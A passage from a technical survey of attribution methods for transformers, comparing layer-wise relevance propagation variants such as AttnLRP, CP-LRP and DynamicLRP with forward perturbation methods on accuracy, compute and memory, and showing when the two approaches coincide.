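Ali and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, tweets, handwritten digits and molecules by adding or removing parts of the input in order of relevance. It did better than existing methods on most tasks. More recently, *Playing the Network Backward* also held the attention weights fixed when extending the alpha-beta rules to the vision transformer ViT-B/16. This gave a localisation score of 0.711, compared with 0.624 when the ordinary gradient passed through the attention block.

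### AttnLRP: dividing relevance between the factors

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send relevance through the attention weights. The backward sweep through an attention block has three steps:

1. Each product α_t·v_t divides its share of the relevance equally between its two factors, so R(α_t) = R(v_t) = ½ · (α_t·v_t / o) · R(o).
2. The relevance of the attention weights passes through softmax to the scores z, using R(z_t) = z_t · (R(α_t) − α_t · Σ_u R(α_u)).
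3. Each score is itself a sum of products of query and key entries, so its relevance again divides equally between the query and the key.

Shapley values justify the equal division. Setting either factor of a product to zero makes the product zero, so both deserve equal credit. The softmax rule comes from a linear approximation at the actual input. AttnLRP handles normalisation the same way as CP-LRP.

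In the example, the values receive 1.5 and 1, and so do the attention weights. The softmax rule then gives the first score 1.1 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 2.5), or about −0.41, and the second score 0. The query and the first key each get half of the −0.41. The negative sign is reasonable, since attending to the first token lowered the output.

These amounts add up to only about 2.1 of the original 5. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the rest to a hidden bias, because softmax produces equal, non-zero weights even when every score is zero. The loss can be large in real networks too. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) tested vision transformers and found that AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 29% of the relevance, while CP-LRP kept 82%. However, the softmax rule located objects better on ViT-B.

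Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by replacing parts of the input with a fill value, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order. They then measured the area between the two output curves, where a larger area indicates a better method.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
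| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On both language tasks, rollout did worse than a random order. On images, AttnLRP's large lead over CP-LRP came mostly from the gamma rule, which AttnLRP used in the linear layers and CP-LRP did not. With the gamma rule, CP-LRP scored 6.06, so the new attention rules contributed very little.

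The rules made more difference in Mixtral 8x7b, which uses a softmax to choose between several feed-forward blocks for each token. On questions the model answered correctly, AttnLRP's top-ranked token was in the marked answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention layers, the figures were 94% and 91%, and gradient-weighted rollout also reached 94%.

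The backward sweep also gives relevance scores for neurons inside the network. The small model Phi-1.5 completed the prompt "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic", and Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold places. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron related to sweets, the model continued the prompt with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

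### Objections to the product and softmax rules

Dividing products equally makes the map depend on how the network groups its multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 · 3) · 4, the 4 gets 12, and the other 12 is split equally between the 2 and the 3, so the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 · (3 · 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. AttnLRP therefore lacks implementation invariance. The paper confirms this with small networks that use attention without softmax, where both groupings are possible. It also reports that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out on the language model BERT.

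The softmax rule has a similar weakness. Adding 1 to both scores in the example changes neither the attention weights nor the output, but the relevance of the scores changes from (−0.41, 0) to about (−0.79, 0.38).

### Getting the same maps from ordinary backpropagation

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can rewrite a few steps so that the forward pass produces the same numbers but the ordinary gradient, multiplied by the input, equals the LRP relevance. This makes it unnecessary to replace the backward calculation in every layer with a special rule, as explicit LRP software does.

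The trick is to mark some quantities as constants, which the software library PyTorch does with a function called detach. Writing constants in square brackets, the replacements are:

- For attention in CP-LRP, α·v becomes [α]·v.
- For a product in AttnLRP, a·b becomes ½·a·b + [½·a·b].
- For normalisation, the standard deviation becomes a constant.
- For an activation function g, g(x) becomes x·[g(x)/x].

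In the product rule, the two halves still add up to a·b, but only the first has a gradient. The gradient with respect to a is ½·b, and multiplying it by a gives ½·a·b, the equal share that AttnLRP requires. AttnLRP's softmax rule needs no replacement because it already equals gradient times input.

The last replacement matters because language models often use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. One of them, SiLU, gives 0.73 for an input of 1, but its slope there is 0.93, so gradient times input would pass down more relevance than the neuron received. The modified function has a slope of 0.73 and passes down the same amount the neuron received. A ReLU needs no change because its slope equals its output divided by its input. This is why basic LRP and gradient times input agree in ReLU networks without biases.

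Ali and colleagues had already used the trick for attention and normalisation. Arras and colleagues extended it to AttnLRP and gave proofs for each type of layer. Their version doesn't divide by small sums, so it needs no stabilising constant, and it ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the explicit implementation in the LXT library. LXT has since adopted the approach. According to its documentation page *How does the Input×Gradient Framework work?*, only the activation, attention and normalisation layers need changing.

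Arras and colleagues then tested the methods on subject-verb agreement, using about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences in which a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the roofs of the house are". The target score was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | Random scores | Gradient times input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
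|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 8.0% | 29.2% | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 27.7% | 26.2% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7% | 32.1% | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.1% | 36.5% | 69.0% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1% | 37.7% | 74.7% | 88.5% |

Gradient times input did slightly worse than chance on GPT-2 small, slightly better on GPT-2 XL and only somewhat better on Llama, so the modifications clearly help. The best version depends on the model. AttnLRP did best on BERT and Llama, but on GPT-2 it did worse than both CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit, a related method that also holds the attention weights fixed. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. The test relies on the assumption that a model that produces the right verb form does so because of the subject, which is plausible but not certain.

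### Relevance for position

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need separate information about each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods assign this information no relevance of its own.

Some transformers add a position vector to each word's vector at the input. If the word contributes 3 to an entry and the position contributes 1, and the entry's relevance is 8, the basic rule gives 6 to the word and 2 to the position. A map that shows only the word's share leaves out the other 2. Many newer models, including Llama, instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the position. A rotation is a multiplication, so Bakish and colleagues use AttnLRP's product rule and give the rotation half of the relevance of the rotated query and key. This would not work with CP-LRP,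 because it gives queries and keys no relevance.

A token's final score is the sum of its word relevance and its position relevance from every layer, counting only positive amounts. The scores therefore no longer add up to the target score.

Bakish and colleagues tested the method by adding or removing tokens in order of relevance and measuring the area under the resulting curve. When they added tokens for multiple-choice questions on LLaMa 3-8B, the area was 0.365 with AttnLRP, 0.377 with the method and 0.374 with position relevance alone. On a LLaMa 2-7B model trained to classify film reviews, the area rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796 with the method, but fell to 0.759 when the method was used without its separate positive sums for each layer. At least part of the gain seems to come from how the method adds up relevance rather than from including position.

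The results for images were also mixed. On three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, the method was better at identifying patches that could be removed without harm, by about 4 points on average for the predicted class. When the most relevant patches were removed first, it did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, though by at most 1.2 points.

### Adapting the rules to new architectures

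Forward methods such as RISE and KernelSHAP can treat a transformer like any other function, so they need no new rules for attention, although someone still has to choose the input parts and the fill value. A backward method needs a rule for every operation, and until recently people had to work out the rules separately for each architecture.

*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) gives an example of this work. Its weather model is based on Swin Transformer V2, which shifts the grid of patches between layers so that neighbouring windows can exchange information. The researchers wrote a wrapper around the attention mechanism to return relevance to its original grid positions, because otherwise the relevance map would not line up with the geography. They also chose rules for passing relevance back through normalisation and residual connections.

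A missing rule may not cause an error message. Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five vision transformers that merge patches or use unusual forms of attention, without adding rules for those operations. In four of them, an unmodified normalisation layer made the relevance at the input sum to zero. In the fifth, the sum was about three times the target score. The maps still looked plausible, because their highest point fell on the object in 80% to 98% of images.

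HiLRP sorts operations into four types: weighted sums, products of two input-dependent quantities, normalisation or gating, and rearrangements. Each type has one rule, so supporting a new model mostly means labelling its parts by type. A check stops the calculation if the rule for normalisation has not been applied to a normalisation layer. On the same five models, HiLRP kept between 13% and 77% of the target score. It does not fully cover MobileViT-v2, which normalises over the whole image. State-space models would need a fifth rule because they mix tokens by a recurrence instead of attention.

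*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which automates more of the process. It uses the computation graph, the record of basic operations that PyTorch keeps for calculating gradients. Most architectures combine the same few operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications, so a rule for each operation can replace separate rules for each type of layer.

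The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of a sum a + b is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch doesn't keep a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues back through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recalculate a and b. It then divides the relevance and passes it along the steps it has already crossed. Lee and Millan Arias call the postponed calculation a promise.

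With rules for 47 kinds of operation, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks, including language models, the speech recogniser Whisper and the state-space model Mamba. It needed no model-specific code. Coverage means only that a rule exists, and the quality of the maps was tested on four networks. On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both had an area between the removal curves of 1.46. On the older image classifier VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and the LRP library Zennit scored 1.69. For questions answered by RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, the top-ranked token was within the correct answer 93.7% and 95.1% of the time, respectively.

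The rule that Lee and Millan Arias describe for additions is questionable because it splits relevance between the terms according to their absolute size. This makes negative contributions look positive, as Bach and colleagues had pointed out.

These tools reduce the programming, but people still choose the rules and their settings. To match AttnLRP on ViT-B-16, Lee and Millan Arias set γ to 130 in the convolutional layer and 0.001 in the linear layers, and sent relevance only through the values, as CP-LRP does. Nishankar and colleagues used a γ of 0.25 in most layers but had to lower it to 0.05 for the convolutional layers of EfficientViT. AttnLRP is still used, for example in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which applies its rules to score the tokens of models that process both images and text.

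## What does each approach cost in time and memory?

A backward method needs about the same amount of computation however many parts the input has, while a forward method needs a forward pass for every change it tests. For a typical photograph, leave-one-out takes about 65 times as much computation as LRP if it removes patches, and about 17,000 times as much if it removes single pixels. But forward methods use less memory and work in some settings where backward methods can't.

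### Why one backward sweep covers every input

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights. The forward pass uses each weight once, which takes a million multiplications. The backward pass uses another million to send the neurons' gradients back through the same weights, which gives the gradients for all 1,000 inputs. Leave-one-out would run the layer 1,001 times, which would take about a billion multiplications.

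The backward pass takes so little computation because there is only one target score, so each neuron has a single gradient that the pass can reuse for every input below it. In the example network, the backward pass first finds gradients of 2 for h1 and 1 for h2, then combines them into 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 for x1 and 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1 for x2. This uses each of the network's six weights once, as a forward pass does. Leave-one-out needs three forward passes, which use the weights 18 times in total.

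The same argument applies to any calculation made of simple steps. If one step computes c = a·b, the backward pass multiplies the gradient of c by b to get the gradient for a, and by a to get the gradient for b, so one forward multiplication leads to two backward ones. Since each step adds only a few operations, computing the gradient of a single output takes at most a small constant multiple of the operations needed to compute the output, however many inputs there are. Researchers call this the cheap gradient principle. LRP follows the same connections with different rules, which according to Achtibat and colleagues add only some element-wise operations to an ordinary backward pass.

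*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) reports that a backward pass through a vision transformer takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. The ratio comes from a paper on training large language models. Training computes gradients for the weights as well as for each layer's inputs, which roughly doubles the multiplications. A heat map doesn't need the weight gradients, so software that skips them can use less computation. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, one LRP map takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

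### Counting the passes

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. Removing them one at a time takes 50,177 forward passes, including one for the unaltered image. Dividing the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removing one patch at a time reduces this to 197 passes.

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that patches reduce computation in proportion to their area but make the map coarser. Patches can also change what the map shows, beyond blurring it. When Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered parts of an image with grey squares of different sizes, the map focused on the main subject only with the larger squares.

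The table gives the number of passes for the main methods. The last column counts each backward pass as two forward passes.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Equivalents for a 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, LRP | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, K steps | K | K | 96 with 32 steps |
| SmoothGrad, N noisy copies | N | N | 150 with 50 copies |
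| Leave-one-out, d parts | d + 1 | 0 | 197 by patch, 50,177 by pixel |
| Score-CAM, K channels | K + 1 | 0 | 513 for VGG16 |
| Mask search, T steps | T | T | 900 with 300 steps |
| LIME, M altered copies | M | 0 | 1,000 with 1,000 copies |
| RISE, N masks | N | 0 | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| KernelSHAP, M masks and B background examples | M·B | 0 | 1,024 with 1,024 masks and one background |
| Exact Shapley values, d parts | 2^d | 0 | about 10^59 by patch |

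Most of these counts agree with those in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. For KernelSHAP, it lists M·d passes, but each mask needs only one run per background example, however many parts the input has. A single map can still take 102,400 runs with 100 background examples and 1,024 masks, the settings Hwang and colleagues used for credit data.

Score-CAM is a forward method that takes its masks from the network's last convolutional layer instead of generating them randomly. This layer produces a coarse picture, called a channel, for each feature it detects. Score-CAM enlarges each channel to the size of the image, masks the image with it, and runs the network on the result to set the channel's weight in the final map. It therefore needs one pass per channel, or 512 passes for VGG16.

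Backward methods take more compute when they average over many copies of the input. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for vision transformers that rotates the image slightly, adds noise and computes a modified gradient. It does this for 50 random samples, then rotates the resulting maps back and averages them. The paper reports no further improvement with more samples. Each sample needs a forward and a backward pass, so a map takes about as much compute as 150 forward passes. That is close to the 197 passes of leave-one-out with patches, a forward method that involves no random draws.

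The important difference is how the number of passes grows with the size of the input. Ancona and colleagues note that some backward methods need several passes, but that the number does not depend on how many features the input has. Doubling an image's width and height gives a forward method four times as many pixels to remove, while Integrated Gradients can still use 32 steps. Each pass also takes longer on a larger image with both approaches.

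### Memory and checkpointing

During a forward pass, a program can discard each layer's values once later layers no longer need them, so the memory used for these values hardly grows with the number of layers. A backward pass needs the values again in reverse order. The simplest solution is to keep all of them, so a network with 100 layers needs room for 100 layers of values.

Checkpointing, a technique developed for training, saves memory by storing only some layers' values and recomputing the rest. Suppose the program keeps only the values after every tenth layer of a 100-layer network. To go back through layers 91 to 100, it starts from the saved values of layer 90, recomputes the ten layers, passes the relevance through them and discards their values. It then does the same for layers 81 to 90, and so on. It holds the values of at most about 20 layers at a time, 10 saved and 10 recomputed,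 instead of 100. Recomputing each group once takes roughly as much computation as one extra forward pass.

If a network has L layers and the program saves every s-th one, it holds about

L/s + s

layers of values. This is smallest when s = √L, which gives 2√L. With four times as many layers, the program therefore needs only twice as much memory for these values.

Achtibat and colleagues list the same square-root growth in memory for AttnLRP in their comparison table, although their text calls it logarithmic. With checkpointing, AttnLRP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, equivalent to about four forward passes. A forward method that removes one token at a time takes one forward pass per token, but its memory use doesn't grow with depth. Wróbel and colleagues also list square-root memory growth for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Both methods average over many copies of the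 input, which doesn't increase the memory needed if the program processes the copies one after another.

The difference in memory can determine which method is usable. Achtibat and colleagues tested versions of the language model LLaMa 2 on a machine with four 40-gigabyte A100 GPUs (graphics processors). A forward method could explain the 70-billion-parameter version with a full context of 4,096 tokens, but AttnLRP needed more memory than the machine had, even with checkpointing.

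By a rough calculation, the model takes up 140 of the 160 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and every head has a weight for each pair of tokens. For 4,096 tokens, that makes about 1.07 billion attention weights per layer, or 2.1 gigabytes. A forward pass can handle them one layer at a time. Checkpointing with groups of nine layers keeps about 19 gigabytes of attention weights in memory at once, which leaves almost no room for anything else. The forward method fits in memory, but it needs about 4,000 passes to produce the map.

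Running several altered inputs in parallel uses up some of the memory that forward methods save. A batch of 64 altered inputs needs about 64 times as much memory for a layer's values as a single input, although the model's parameters are stored only once.

### Measured run times

Ayyar and colleagues timed several methods on ViT-B/16, a 12-layer vision transformer, using a single A40 GPU. The gradient-weighted relevance method in the table is by Chefer, Gur and Wolf.

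| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.032 |
| AttnLRP | 2 | 1 | 0.090 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 2 | 1 | 0.182 |

Grad-CAM took about three times as long as rollout, which is expected if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. AttnLRP took about eight times as long as rollout, although we would expect only four times from its pass count. Gradient-weighted relevance took twice as long as AttnLRP with the same number of passes. Pass counts are therefore useful for predicting hundredfold differences in running time, but not two- or threefold ones.

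Formulas for how computation grows with network size can be misleading. In the comparison by Ayyar and colleagues, rollout appears to need more computation than AttnLRP because its formula includes multiplying the attention matrices, while the formula for AttnLRP treats whole passes through the network as a constant. In practice, those multiplications take very little time. Ayyar and colleagues' own method, which filters the attention maps after combining them across layers, took 0.012 seconds per image, almost the same as rollout.

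Some of AttnLRP's extra time probably comes from its software. If the simpler implementation by Arras and colleagues sped up the vision transformer as much as it did their language models, AttnLRP would take about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds per image.

Ayyar and colleagues did not time any forward methods, but their figure for rollout gives a rough estimate. Rollout includes a complete forward pass, so a pass takes at most about 0.011 seconds. Running the altered images one at a time would then take:

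- about 2 seconds for leave-one-out with 196 patches
- about 44 seconds for RISE with 4,000 masks
- about 9 minutes for leave-one-out with single pixels.

Batching would shorten these times. In 2017, Ancona and colleagues wrote that forward methods could take hours for a single image, and Stefani and colleagues still say that removing pixels one by one takes several hours. These estimates now seem too pessimistic for a network of this size on a modern GPU, though they may hold for much larger networks or for methods that try several fills at each position. Even so, nine minutes is about 6,000 times as long as AttnLRP took.

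For language models, the number of passes depends on the length of the prompt. Unless the method groups tokens or uses other shortcuts, removing the tokens of a 4,096-token prompt one at a time takes 4,097 passes, about a thousand times as much computation as AttnLRP with checkpointing. Achtibat and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on vision transformers but left it out of their tests on large language models because it would have required too much computation.

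### When a forward method is the better choice

Forward methods are practical when the input has few parts. For a table with ten features, leave-one-out takes 11 passes, and running all 1,024 combinations gives exact Shapley values. Forward methods are also practical for a long prompt if the question is which of five documents affected the answer. Leave-one-out then takes six passes, and exact Shapley values take 32. A backward method would still need less total computation, but the saving hardly matters at this scale, and the forward method directly measures the effect of removing a document.

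Forward methods also suit large parallel systems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes RISE as "embarrassingly parallel" because no run depends on another's result. A thousand GPUs could each process four of 4,000 masks, producing the map in about the time of four passes. The total computation and the electricity bill would stay the same. Mask searches don't benefit in this way, because each step starts from the previous step's mask.

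A forward method can also take less computation when someone wants maps for many target scores. One run of a classifier returns the logits for all its classes, so the same 197 runs provide a patch map for every class. A backward method needs a separate sweep for each class. If each sweep counts as two forward passes, the backward method takes more computation once there are 99 classes, and mapping all 1,000 classes of a typical image classifier would take the equivalent of about 2,000 forward passes.

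If a company offers a model only through an interface, outsiders can usually use only forward methods, and they pay for every query. Removing each token of a 4,000-token prompt in turn means sending about 16 million tokens. The method also needs a score, such as the probability of the answer. If the interface returns only text, users have to estimate that probability by sending each prompt many times and counting how often the answer appears, which makes even leave-one-out results random.

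Some software for running trained models has no backward pass. Other programs use fast routines that don't keep the values a backward method requires. Achtibat and colleagues, for example, could not use FlashAttention in their cost measurements, because it speeds up attention by never storing the full table of attention weights, which AttnLRP and rollout both need. A forward method that changes only the input can use such software without modification. AtMan is also a forward method, but it suppresses tokens inside the attention layers, so it needs access to the attention weights.

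### When the map is part of an optimisation loop

Time and memory matter most when a program needs maps repeatedly. Chen and colleagues wrote that forward methods take a lot of time and may introduce randomness. They altered 50,000 images in about ten small steps each, lowering the heat map of the correct class at every step. They therefore needed at least 500,000 maps, and the gradient of each map with respect to the image to know which way to change the pixels.

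Computing 500,000 LRP maps takes about as much computation as 1.5 million forward passes. Computing a map is itself a series of simple steps, so the cheap gradient principle applies again. If differentiating a map takes twice as much computation as producing it, doing both for all 500,000 maps takes about as much as 4.5 million forward passes.

With 4,000 masks per map, RISE would require two billion forward passes, not counting gradients. At 0.011 seconds per pass, these would take about eight months on a single GPU without batching. Computing the gradient of a RISE map also requires a backward pass for every mask, which would bring the total to the equivalent of about six billion forward passes, over 1,300 times as many as with LRP.

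Drawing new masks at each step would also change the objective at random, so a map could appear weaker because of the new masks rather than the change to the image. Keeping the same masks would prevent this, but the program might find changes that weaken the map only for those masks. The computation is a bigger obstacle than the randomness, which alone would not rule out the approach, since training a neural network also uses noisy gradients from random batches of data.

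A forward method without sampling would give the same objective every time but would still be slow. Leave-one-out with 196 patches, for example, would need 98.5 million forward passes for the 500,000 maps, about 66 times as much computation as LRP.

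## When do the two approaches give the same answer?

Forward and backward methods give the same map when the network is linear and the methods use the same fill value. In non-linear networks their maps usually differ, but one forward method and one backward method converge to the same map for almost any network. Two forward methods can also give very different maps.

### Linear networks

Suppose the target score is y = 3·x1 + x2 and the input is (3, 1), which gives y = 10. Setting x1 to zero lowers y by 9, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 1. The gradient is (3, 1), and multiplying it by the input also gives (9, 1). LRP divides the 10 in proportion to each input's contribution, which again gives 9 and 1. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that these three methods, along with Integrated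 Gradients and DeepLIFT, agree on every linear function if they all use zero as the fill value or reference. Shapley values agree too, because the order of removal makes no difference when inputs don't interact.

Leave-one-out gives (6, 0) with a fill value of 1. A backward method matches this only if it multiplies the gradient by each input's distance from 1 instead of from zero.

The plain gradient, (3, 1), differs from all of these even in a linear network, because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Ancona and colleagues describe a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·A + 10·B, where A and B are two investments. An extra dollar in B returns almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in A. But if the investor puts $100,000 in A and $1,000 in B, A contributes $105,000 and B only $10,000.

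The two approaches can disagree when inputs interact. In the example network, removing each input alone lowers the output by 8 and 1, but removing both lowers it by 10, so no pair of scores can add up to match all three drops. Leave-one-out matches the single removals, while gradient times input matches the total. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied can match every possible removal only if the network behaves linearly. In their tests, a very shallow network that classified film reviews was almost linear, and all the methods gave equivalent results.

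### Why LRP equals gradient times input

In ReLU networks, LRP's basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input even though the network is not linear. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, derived this while introducing an early version of DeepLIFT. The proof is short if we track each neuron's relevance per unit of activation, c_k = R_k / a_k. The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance by the sum of its incoming contributions. For an active ReLU neuron that sum equals its activation, so the rule becomes

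R_j = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · c_k

and therefore

c_j = Σ_k w_jk · c_k

where k runs over the active neurons in the layer above. This is the chain rule for gradients. Inactive neurons drop out of both calculations, because they have no relevance and their slope is zero. At the output, c is y/y = 1, which is also the gradient of y with respect to itself. Since both calculations start from 1 and take the same steps, c equals the gradient in every layer, and an input's relevance is its value times its gradient.

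In the example network, c is 2 for h1 and 1 for h2. This gives 2 + 1 = 3 for x1 and 2 − 1 = 1 for x2. Multiplying these by the input (3, 1) gives (9, 1), whereas leave-one-out gives (8, 1).

The equality also holds in networks with biases if LRP includes the bias in the neuron's sum. Gradient times input then gives the same map without dividing by sums that might be close to zero.

The equality can fail for other activation functions, because their slope can differ from the ratio of output to input that LRP uses. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, gives about 0.5025 for an input of 0.01, so its ratio is about 50, while its slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids.

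### When leave-one-out matches the gradient

Leave-one-out can also be written in terms of gradients. With a fill value of zero, Ancona and colleagues express it as

score_i = x_i · (average gradient for input i as it rises from 0 to x_i)

with the other inputs fixed. In the example network, the gradient for x1 is 2 while x1 is below x2 and 3 once it is above. As x1 rises from 0 to 3 with x2 fixed at 1, it spends a third of the way at 2 and two thirds at 3. The average is 8/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the leave-one-out score of 8. Gradient times input uses only the final slope of 3, which gives 9.

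Both methods give x2 a score of 1, because the gradient stays at 1 from 0 to 1. So in a ReLU network, leave-one-out and gradient times input agree on any input whose removal doesn't switch a neuron on or off. Changing an input slightly is less likely to switch a neuron than removing it completely, so forward and backward methods should agree more closely when the forward method makes only small changes.

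### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of N noisy copies of the input, is a backward method that also nudges the input:

map = (1/N) · Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k)

where each ε_k comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, introduced it to make gradient maps less speckled. They changed an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference and plotted the gradient for one pixel along the way. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient fluctuated sharply. They concluded that an average over nearby images would be more meaningful than the gradient at one point. Computing that average exactly is infeasible for an input with so many dimensions, so they sampled. SmoothGrad is therefore random for the same reason that many forward methods are.

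Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well and that using more than 50 copies made little difference.

In the example network, a neuron switches off when the noise makes its sum negative. With σ = 1, h1 stays on in 99.8% of copies and h2 in 92.1%. The average gradient is therefore about (2.92, 1.07), close to the plain gradient of (3, 1).

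*Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the SmoothGrad average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose output is the average of f over the noisy copies. This isn't true if a program takes absolute values before averaging. If a pixel's gradient is 3 in half the copies and −3 in the other half, the blurred network's gradient for that pixel is 0, but the average absolute value is 3.

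### A forward method with the same limit

Agarwal and colleagues showed that a forward method can estimate the same map without computing gradients. Their method, C-LIME, is a version of LIME for continuous inputs. It adds normally distributed noise to the input instead of removing parts, runs the network on each noisy copy, fits a linear function to the outputs by least squares and uses that function's weights as the map. C-LIME gives every copy equal influence, because the noise already keeps most copies near the original, and it does not limit the number of non-zero weights.

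Their theorem says that with the same noise, the two methods have the same expected map:

SmoothGrad(x) = C-LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a))

Here a is a noisy copy of the input x, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and cov(a, f(a)) is the vector of covariances between each input and the output. If the noise is independent across inputs and has variance σ² for each, the score for input i is cov(a_i, f(a)) / σ². The theorem covers ReLU networks because it only requires the gradient to exist almost everywhere.

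The proof derives the formula separately for each method. With a single input, the normal density p has the slope p'(a) = −(a − x)·p(a)/σ². Integration by parts then gives the expected gradient:

E[f'(a)] = ∫ f'(a)·p(a) da = −∫ f(a)·p'(a) da = E[(a − x)·f(a)] / σ² = cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

This is Stein's lemma. The slope of C-LIME's least-squares line is the same expression, the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. With several inputs, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ replaces dividing by σ².

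Both approaches give 1/2 for a single ReLU with an input of 0. Half of the noisy copies are positive and have a slope of 1, and the other half have a slope of 0, so SmoothGrad's average slope is 1/2. The covariance of the noisy input a and ReLU(a) is the average of a² with the negative copies counted as zero, which is σ²/2. Dividing by the noise variance σ² gives 1/2.

The shared map depends on the noise level. In the example network, it moves from (3, 1) with very little noise to (2.92, 1.07) with σ = 1. It approaches (1.5, 0.5) as σ becomes very large, because each neuron is then on only half the time. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) explains that taking a gradient amplifies rapid (high-frequency) variations in the network's output and adding noise suppresses them, so the noise level affects which features stand out. The paper also proves that, for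 a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients, different noise levels can produce contradictory maps.

Noise also makes the map more stable when the input changes. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the expected map moves at most G/(2σ) times as far as the input does, where G is the largest possible length of the gradient. When σ = 1, moving the input from (1.01, 1) to (0.99, 1) changes each smoothed score by at most about 0.01, although the same move makes the example network's plain gradient jump.

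### How many samples each method needs

The two methods share a limit, but Agarwal and colleagues derived very different bounds on how many samples are enough to get close to it. For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds are

SmoothGrad: n ≥ C · (G/ε)² · ln(d/δ)

C-LIME: n ≥ C · d · ln(d/δ) / m²

where d is the number of inputs, C is a constant that can differ between the two, and m is the smallest of εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ². With δ = 0.05, going from 10 inputs to 10,000 multiplies SmoothGrad's bound by about 2.3 and C-LIME's by about 2,300, if everything else stays the same.

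The extra factor d arises because a gradient contains d numbers, one for each input, while a forward pass returns a single target score. If the network is linear, SmoothGrad finds the exact map from one copy, but C-LIME has to find d weights and a constant, so it needs at least d + 1 forward passes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so C-LIME needs at least 150,529 forward passes for least squares to have a unique solution. SmoothGrad with 50 copies takes about as much computation as 150 forward passes. Grouping the pixels into patches would reduce C-LIME's disadvantage, and with ten inputs the difference hardly matters.

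These are upper bounds, so they don't show how many samples either method actually needs. The bound for SmoothGrad assumes that the gradient's length is at most G, while the bound for C-LIME assumes that the output lies between −1 and 1. G can grow with the number of inputs, d. If the gradient is 1 for every input, its length is √d, so G² brings the factor d back into the SmoothGrad bound. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) also points out that the largest gradient depends implicitly on the network's weights.

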